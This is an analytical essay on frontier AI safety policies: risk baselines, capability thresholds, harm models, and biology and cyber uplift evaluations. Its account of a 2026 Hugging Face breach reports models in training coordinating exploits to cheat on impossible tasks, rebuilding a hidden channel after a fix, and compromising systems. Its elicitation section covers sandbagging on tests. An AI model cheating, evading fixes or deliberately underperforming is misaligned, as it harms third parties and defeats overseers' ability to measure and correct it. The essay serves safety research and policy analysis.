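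METR, the non-profit research organisation that first proposed responsible scaling policies, compares companies' frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. Recurring elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting. Two frameworks can share all of these and still treat the same model differently if the model's uplift is measured against a 2021 baseline in one and against products currently on sale in the other.

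### The dispute over baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. The dispute is mostly about whether this baseline should include other companies' models. Alaga and Chen warned in 2025 that if each developer compares its model with those already available, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise.

Suppose novices have a 1% chance of success at a dangerous task, and developers may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than one percentage point. After five releases that each add the full point, the chance is 6%, six times the original, and no developer has broken the rule. With the baseline fixed at 1%, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

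Developers reply that they can control only the risk they add. If a rival's model is freely available and gives the same help, withholding their own may not prevent any attacks. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Its current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed it to keeping risk acceptably low whatever others did.

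The developers' reply is strongest when a rival's model is a real substitute that nobody can withdraw, such as one whose weights anyone can download. It is weaker when the rival could still fix its safeguards, because a second unsafe model would leave the danger in place even after the rival did so. No company controls the baseline alone, but the leading companies together create most of it, and each company's release gives the next a reason to release its own model.

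OpenAI fixes the baseline for its biology threshold but lets the required safeguards depend on competitors. The threshold compares a model with 2021 tools, so a rival's release cannot move a model back below High. But if OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

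These conditions slow the drift but do not prevent it. A promise to be safer than the other developer lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards each time that developer weakens its own. The condition about overall risk would stop this only if OpenAI measured the increase in risk from a fixed point, and the framework does not specify one.

Anthropic requires itself to explain more when it relies on marginal risk. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must describe the competition, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when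 a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

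In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This mixed assessment of the wording seems fair. Anthropic now makes fewer promises about the level of risk and more about disclosing it, which helps only if someone outside the company can act on the disclosure.

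Fixed baselines become harder to test against every year, because as AI spreads into search engines and other software, it is harder to arrange a control group limited to the tools of 2021. Evaluators can still estimate the comparison, for example from older trials, but with less certainty. Reporting the uplift against both a fixed year and the tools now available would show how much risk had built up since that year and how much the latest model had added.

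### Why the tests are missing

Neither company specifies which tests would show that a model had crossed its thresholds. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to give much detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, but doesn't prescribe how a developer should make that argument.

Anthropic reached this position after trying a more specific one. Its first policy, from 2023, included numbers such as a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. In October 2024 it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks, or can be so easy that a model passes them well before it is dangerous. Its best tests were also changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

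There is good evidence for part of this argument. In a 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. A precise number is of little use if nobody can measure it. But the policy had to state a requirement for anyone to see that Anthropic had missed it. The same review reported that a round of tests had finished three days late, which nobody could have known without a fixed interval.

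*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises version 2 of the framework for giving no details of the capability evaluations and not yet specifying the safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but it combines the results with other evidence in an overall judgement. If a company can choose or reinterpret its tests after seeing the results, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the standard changed.

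Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI fully tracks a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. More detailed tests would not solve this and could make it worse if developers paid less attention to anything without a test.

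Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. Its own policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public could not properly assess the conclusions. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger that review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one.

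Anthropic could meet the critics' objection without freezing its tests for years. It could keep changing the tests but hold fixed the environment they are meant to represent, including the actor's training, the tools, the baseline and the time allowed. It has already done much of this in its threshold for novel weapons.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI will have to decide how specific to be when it replaces its current framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

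Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter isolation and monitoring, a two-week pause in some training, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI also promised to revise the framework to reflect future models' capabilities "and the environments in which they operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dated from 2023. No replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording still applies.

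The promise to consider environments came after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by tightening limits on internet access in its research environment and strengthening the barriers around programs that models write. The current cyber thresholds describe how well the target is protected but not what access the model has at the start, and the breach is a reason to include both.

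## Which environments matter for risk

A threat model specifies an actor, resources and defences, and so describes a set of environments that a capability test can try to reproduce. A threshold designer who wants to combine several threat models into an environment distribution also has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyberattack scenarios, ranging from email phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each scenario they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt. Multiplying these four quantities gives the expected damage per year.

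This product has the same form as the weighted averages used earlier to measure generality. The chance of success corresponds to performance, and the other three quantities make up the weight. An environment's weight should therefore be the number of harmful attempts multiplied by the harm a success would do.

A score that weights environments by frequency of use can miss a large increase in risk. Suppose that each year people use a model for a billion office tasks and for 100 attempts at an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If a new model raised the attackers' chance of success from 1% to 5%, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a year, but the score would hardly change because the attack would count for only one ten-millionth of it.

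Millions of small frauds can add up to more damage than one disaster, so they can still matter when environments are weighted by harm. If a threshold is meant only for catastrophes, its designer should leave the small frauds out. The designer should also keep the total harm alongside the average, because rescaling the weights to add up to 1 makes models easier to compare but no longer shows whether the expected harm is five deaths or 5,000.

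Most of the severe threats in developers' frameworks arise in three kinds of environment: people seeking help with a harmful project, systems operating by themselves against defended computers, and the developer's own organisation.

### People seeking help with a harmful project

When a model gives advice, a person still has to do the work. For biological and chemical weapons, the outcome depends most on that person's skill and access to equipment and materials. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommend reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user:

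- Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but physical work still holds them back.
- Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same advice.
- Insiders at a laboratory can get around checks meant for outsiders, which makes safeguards in the model less effective.
- State programmes may gain less in proportion, because they start from a high level. But even a modest gain could matter a great deal when they have specialists and advanced facilities to use it.

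More skill does not always mean less uplift. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more uplift than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Much laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models beat those without them on seven of eight sets of digital tasks. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant gain in the laboratory trial mentioned earlier. Some researchers think the tacit-skill barrier is exaggerated, and automation may lower it. In one set of experiments that Chan and colleagues review, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following scripts from an OpenAI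 model. A threshold for this class should therefore specify whether the actor has automated equipment.

Defences and time matter too. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but a test that only checks whether a model's advice is correct omits this defence. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks, so an actor with a month may get only a few attempts, while an actor with two years gets many.

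### Autonomous operation against defended computer systems

A cyberattack needs little or no physical work, so a model with a suitable scaffold could carry out every technical step. Human skill matters less than it does in a laboratory, although people may still choose the target and collect any ransom. The outcome depends mainly on the target's defences and the access the model starts with.

Defences also determine how many attempts the attacker gets. A system that can fail unnoticed can keep trying, but if a failure sets off an alarm, the system may get only one attempt. More time or computing power then helps much less.

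Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware attacks on small and large companies. In their estimates, better AI considerably increased the number of attackers targeting small companies and the number of successful attacks. For large companies, the number of attackers hardly changed and successes rose only modestly. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets, but the number of successes grew faster for small ones. A single measure of "cyber capability" would hide these differences, which matter for defence.

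Across the nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the increase in harm. AI could raise the number of attackers, their chance of success, or the damage from each success. The weights in the environment distribution therefore depend partly on the model under test, and a cyber range that measures only the chance of success will miss part of the increase in harm.

### The developer's own organisation

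Inside an AI company, models write code, run experiments and may have access to the systems that train and test later models, so harm could occur without an outside attacker breaking in. Access and oversight make the biggest difference to risk in this class of environment, which is why Anthropic has a usage threshold.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why both matter. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had accidentally given models in training some impossible tasks weeks before the breach. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, and they later used it while compromising systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

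Equally capable models would have had a harder time coordinating without the shared infrastructure. Human skill also mattered, since staff might have stopped the later breach if they had investigated the cause of the outage more thoroughly. Time also matters in this class, because a system that runs for weeks has many more chances to find a weakness, and its overseers have more chances to notice.

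### Letting risk inform capability thresholds

If environments should count according to expected harm, limiting harm directly may seem simpler, as other industries do. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend a more indirect approach for AI. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then use a risk model, a description of how a capability could lead to harm, to find the capability at which risk would exceed that threshold. It would base its decisions mainly on tests for that capability.

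In the earlier example, 20 groups a year attempted an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If the limit were 100 additional expected deaths a year, a model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.5 percentage points, because 20 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 100. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, it could raise the chance for each of the other two by up to 5 points. The same calculation shows how many groups safeguards must block once a model exceeds the 0.5-point threshold.

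Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting with risk:

- A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company treat cyber and biological risks consistently.
- A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- Risk includes likelihood. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm. That can make thresholds too strict if attackers cannot get the model or if society has good defences.

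Their main doubt is whether anyone can estimate the risk. There is little data on past incidents, rare extreme events are hard to predict, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates.

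Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite existing limits for accidents killing 1,000 people that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until estimates become more reliable.

Murray and colleagues' work supports this caution. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies, and one of them gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently without noticing. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on language models to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they had both kinds of estimate, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the models'. Murray and colleagues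 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Rough estimates can still be useful for setting thresholds. They could show that a company's cyber threshold allows a thousand times as much expected harm as its biology threshold, but not whether a particular model is just above or below a limit.

### Putting numbers into a harm model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out this kind of calculation so that different companies' thresholds could be compared. For each route to harm, j, they write

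E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the baseline, meaning the expected harm without AI, and add up the differences:

ΔE[H] = Σ (E[Hⱼ] with AI − E[Hⱼ] without AI)

Finally, they multiply by an exposure factor, s, that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through an online service. They assume it is 2 if anyone can download the weights, and much lower if only vetted customers have access.

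For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year without AI and divide it among ten routes. One route is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attacks a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attacks, and that 60% of the added attacks would succeed. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

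The additional harm across all ten routes totals $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available. It would be twice as high if the weights were downloadable, but only about $0.3 billion if the developer restricted the model to vetted customers.

These figures only illustrate the method. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the numbers for the ten routes to add up to $500 billion. They chose the exposure factors without measurements, so the benefit of vetting customers is an assumption. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders.

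The 60% success rate also comes from the wrong environment. Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs in a later test on AISI's simulated company network, which had no active defenders. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied estimates for the separate stages of an attack and got 8.4% for what should be the same quantity. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

The $12 billion also includes only the added attacks. If the existing attackers used the model too and succeeded 60% of the time, ransomware damage to large companies would rise by $32 billion, from $100 billion to $132 billion.

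Anterola and colleagues put most weight on a more modest conclusion, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion in expected harm a year, which holds across the whole confidence interval for the baseline. With the 8.4% success rate and the central baseline, the two routes against large companies would still add about $2.5 billion. The researchers base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model can complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget, rather than on the dollar figures. This fits Koessler and colleagues' advice to use risk as a guide and capability as the trigger.

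Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases. Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack either, and casualty figures are hypothetical. No existing test covers the whole chain of steps while also remaining difficult for current models and having the support of several organisations. Anterola and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to estimate AI's effect on each stage, although nobody could check these judgements against real attacks.

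One threshold for automated AI research is based on the speed of progress, because such research has no single path to harm. It is set at five times a company's earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. Mythos Preview was calculated to have reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### When breadth is dangerous

Many harmful plans fail unless every stage succeeds. If a plan has six stages, its chance of success is

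P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of completing a stage once the earlier stages have succeeded. With 0.9 at every stage, the whole plan succeeds with a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. Lowering one stage to 0.1 reduces that to 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.06. The average across the stages falls only from 0.90 to 0.77.

A broad range of skills is dangerous when it covers every stage of a single harmful plan. A model that improves at poetry, accounting and chess has become more general, but it has not become more dangerous unless a stage of such a plan requires one of those skills. A much less general model could be more dangerous if its few skills covered a whole plan.

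Anterola and colleagues also divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The main barrier to planning is information, which models already provide well, but several later stages depend on physical work or tacit skill. Large improvements in planning may do little to raise the overall chance of success while those barriers remain. For this reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using risk models to find the critical bottlenecks.

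A weak stage matters less when there is more than one way through it. If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting into a network by phishing and an independent 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Ten independent tries at the stage with a 0.1 chance would raise the success rate of the whole plan from 6% to 38%.

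An attacker whose model fails at one stage could also hire a specialist who succeeds at that stage 80% of the time, giving an overall 47% chance of success. The specialist could be another AI system. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, warns that general AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that do not show up when evaluators test either one alone. An agent could choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs for a user who could not operate it. Evaluators would then need to test the model, tools and people together.

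### Dangerous systems that are not general

A narrow system can be dangerous when the actor already has everything else a plan requires. The next table uses invented numbers to compare two actors with the same six-stage plan. A novice has a 0.3 chance of success at each stage. An expert team has a 0.9 chance at five stages but 0.1 at the sixth. The narrow tool raises one weak stage to 0.9, and the general assistant raises every stage below 0.8 to 0.8.

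| Actor | No AI | Narrow tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.07% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Expert team | 6% | 53% | 47% |

The narrow tool triples the novice's chance, but the chance remains tiny. The tool helps the expert team slightly more than the general assistant does. A threshold based only on novices, or only on general systems, would miss this case.

Biological design tools are the main real example of a narrow AI system that matters for risk. They are trained on biological data, and scientists use them for work such as designing proteins. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as narrow but highly capable, and warn that people could misuse them in several steps of developing a weapon. At a meeting organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some experts worried that general models would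 give more people access to biological knowledge, while others worried that specialised tools would increase what sophisticated actors can do.

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 advanced tools assessed were in the highest category of concern, and another 15 needed case-by-case review. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source. They also describe a drug discovery model that researchers repurposed to look for toxic molecules, which listed tens of thousands of candidates within hours. The model needed no general ability to do this, although it completed only one stage, and somebody would still have had to make and test the molecules.

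Such tools fall outside the Seoul commitments, which cover only general-purpose models. They are also hard to test. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that designing a new virus with a tool and then measuring how harmful it is would probably be too dangerous and too expensive. GovAI suggests that governments regularly review the published evidence instead.

### Generality, capability and control

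A system can be dangerous without being general, so it helps to measure generality separately from other properties that affect risk. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) distinguish generality from capability and control. They derive capability and generality from the curve of success against difficulty, as in the metric for single agents described earlier.

By control they mean how reliable and deliberate the agent's own behaviour is, not how well people control the agent. For agent π in environment μ, they define it as

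c(π, μ) = H_max − H(μ, π)

H is the entropy of the states the agent is likely to visit, which measures how unpredictable its path is, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. Control is therefore high when the agent's path varies little. An agent's overall control is its average control over the environments where it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

In one example, an agent has a limited number of steps to reach a goal on a grid. Some squares are pits it cannot escape. A grid's difficulty is the chance that an agent moving at random would fail, and risk is the chance of falling into a pit. An agent that reaches the goal only when it is nearby is general but not very capable. An agent that reaches goals only in the upper half of the grid is more specialised, because it fails at some easy tasks.

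Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk on the grid, because a predictable agent is less likely to stray into a pit. They give no experimental results, and the conclusion does not quite follow from their definitions. Control is an average over environments where the agent usually succeeds, so its chance of falling into a pit there is already no more than δ. The agent could still fall into a pit every time in all the other environments.

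The grid also represents accidents, which reliability affects differently from misuse. A reliable system makes a hospital safer, but it also helps an attacker. Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise that control improves safety only when the system's goals are acceptable.

The distinction between capability, generality and reliability is still useful for threshold design, because the importance of each depends on the environment. An attacker needs a system that is capable and reliable enough to get through the difficult stages of an attack, but the system may not need to be general if helpers can do the rest. Inside a developer's own organisation, a system could cause harm accidentally by behaving unpredictably, or deliberately by reliably pursuing the wrong goal.

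### Threats that nobody listed

Any list of environments may omit the worst threat. Koessler and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" among their doubts about risk estimates, and CSIS accepts that pre-release tests cannot cover every scenario. Burden and Hernández-Orallo give a reason to expect the problem to grow. As systems surpass people at difficult tasks, they may find solutions that people did not anticipate.

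The models that breached Hugging Face did so to get answers that would help them cheat on a test. A list of threats from criminals and hostile states would not have included that motive. But the models exploited an unknown software flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems, which are familiar stages of a cyberattack. Tests of those stages could have revealed the capability even if nobody had foreseen why a model would use it.

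Many plans, including some that nobody has thought of yet, share the same stages. Threshold designers can therefore reduce the problem by listing stages and conditions, such as "moves between systems without detection, starting from an employee's account", in addition to complete scenarios involving particular attackers.

This answer does not work for a new kind of harm with unfamiliar stages. Giving unknown harms a small weight would not solve the problem either, because nobody can say how large they might be. Developers and governments therefore have to keep looking for new threats and revising the list. CSIS recommends repeated tests, incident reports and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes substantially, and RAND plans an observatory that would search automatically for new biological tools. Some safeguards, such as restricting a system's access and recording what it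 does, can also help against threats nobody has identified.

A developer whose model stays below a threshold should claim only that it did so in the listed environments. A threshold that didn't list environments would protect no better against unforeseen risks, and outsiders would find it harder to notice which environments were missing.

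## What test results show about real environments

Evaluators can't safely test models in most of the environments that matter for risk, so they use substitutes such as written questions, practice networks and laboratory tasks with harmless materials. Threshold decisions therefore depend on inferring performance in the real environment from performance in the substitute.

Inferring what a system can do in a real environment from its test score takes two steps. Let s be the system's score, T the best it could achieve in the test environment, and R the best it could achieve in the real one. The first step goes from s to T, and the second from T to R. Apart from luck and cheating, s can't exceed T, so if s is a wrong estimate of T, it is usually too low. The difference, T − s, is the elicitation gap. Clumsy prompts, a small computing budget, missing tools, and a model that recognises the test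 and holds back all widen it.

A test overstates the danger in real environments if it leaves out defenders, physical work or unclear goals. It understates the danger if it withholds something real attackers have, such as colleagues or several months to prepare.

Suppose a model completes 30% of practice attacks in a test but would complete 60% with better elicitation. Its real success rate would be 15% if live defenders stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks, and 45% if they stopped only a quarter. A list of a test's flaws therefore doesn't show whether its score is too high or too low unless evaluators also measure how much each flaw matters.

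### Written tests in biology

It is safest to infer what a model can do in a real environment from a test when the model fails an easy test despite strong elicitation and the real environment offers no extra help. Developers used biology benchmarks in roughly this way while models still did worse than human experts. METR (2026) explains that benchmarks stopped providing this reassurance once models overtook the experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

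The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of them with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, but not whether a model could help someone carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists a score of about 61% for the model, compared with 21.6% for experts. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it reflects what the model knows rather than how much it would help an ordinary user. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, which is some evidence that the score reflects real knowledge.

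Even a modest step towards realism can lower scores. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on an earlier version of the biology benchmark. The new questions require models to write their own answers, and often to find or read files first. Charts chosen for publication may also be easier to interpret than ordinary results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, and introduces 100 tasks based on raw data.

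Written tests can include people as well as models. Chan and colleagues describe an early study in which OpenAI gave some of 100 participants access to GPT-4 and found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in their answers about creating biological threats. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. By 2026, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that access to AI models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

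### Novices in a laboratory

It is much harder to find out whether novices can use this help in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tried between June and August 2025, in the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier. No participant had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

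Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The table compares these results with novices' results on two written tests, the Virology Capabilities Test and a similar one about human pathogens.

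| What novices did | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The result in the last row is too imprecise to show whether AI helped or hurt. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

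The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made success five times as likely, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did.

The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. It had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, although the plausible range included no effect.

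Experts had expected much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Knowing the science well evidently didn't make people good at predicting what novices could do, which is a reason to be cautious when a risk model relies on expert judgement.

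### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

Laboratory work requires tacit skill, which is one explanation for the gap between the written tests and the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit skill is the main explanation, better advice may not help much, and the gap could last through several generations of models.

Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looks at the DNA task, which began with choosing the right materials and method, a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main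 obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. That rate may be too high for novices in general, because the people who got the first step right may also have been better at the practical work. Still, a large share of the failures happened before practical skill could matter.

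Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the trial's participants, and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, although correcting one step may only expose the next obstacle. No comparable laboratory trial with newer models appears to have come out by early December 2026. After seeing the first results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of a group using AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

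The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that made it easier and ways that made it harder. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and they couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. A determined group could take a year and recruit someone with experience.

A trial with novices does not show what experts could do. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. Novices would lack the expertise and equipment that let the researchers sort through many failures. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because success is difficult to define in advance when the work is new.

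Automation could eventually weaken the practical barrier for everyone. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, and nobody tested whether a novice could use the system to do dangerous work. AutoDNA is evidence that the environment is changing, but how much it would help a novice is unknown.

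### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

In the Active Site trial, the novices had only four hours of training in how to use the models and had to get good answers out of them on their own. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using the models more apparently did not make up for not knowing what to ask.

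Whether this counts as weak elicitation depends on the threat model. If a threshold concerns novices, their difficulty in using the model is part of the real environment, and an evaluator who removed it would overstate the danger. If the threshold concerns a skilled team, leaving that difficulty in would understate the danger. The finding that newer models handle poor questions better matters in both cases, because a novice now needs less skill to get the model's best advice.

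When a model works alone, the evaluator has to do the elicitation. Results in AISI's April tests were still improving when the computing budget ran out, and Booz Allen found that a simple scaffold could erase a ranking of models. The gap between a model's test result and what it can do can also grow after the test. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a result from the week of release reflects only the tools available that week.

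The elicitation gap also widens if a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model could hide dangerous abilities this way until after deployment. If a model could complete 60% of a set of attacks, but recognised half its runs as tests and failed those on purpose, it would score 30%. Running the test ten times as often would reduce the random error in that score, but the score would still understate the model's ability by half.

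Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging, such as failures on tasks easier than ones the model has already solved. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little training could explain. Neither check is conclusive, because uneven results are common even in models that are not sandbagging, and a model that detects the training might sandbag there too.

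Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour without changing its capabilities. A model might attack a practice network because it believes no real person will be harmed, or avoid an attack because it believes evaluators are watching. Such a test could still measure capability accurately while misrepresenting what the model would choose to do in deployment.

### Practice networks without defenders

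Many cyber tests have an advantage in realism because real attacks also take place on computers. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Folkerts and colleagues (2026) used the same range to track the progress of AI agents. Anterola and colleagues call it the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out a long attack independently, but caution that it doesn't directly estimate success in real cybercrime. One reason is that every run starts from the same entry point, so the range doesn't test whether a model could find its own way into the network.

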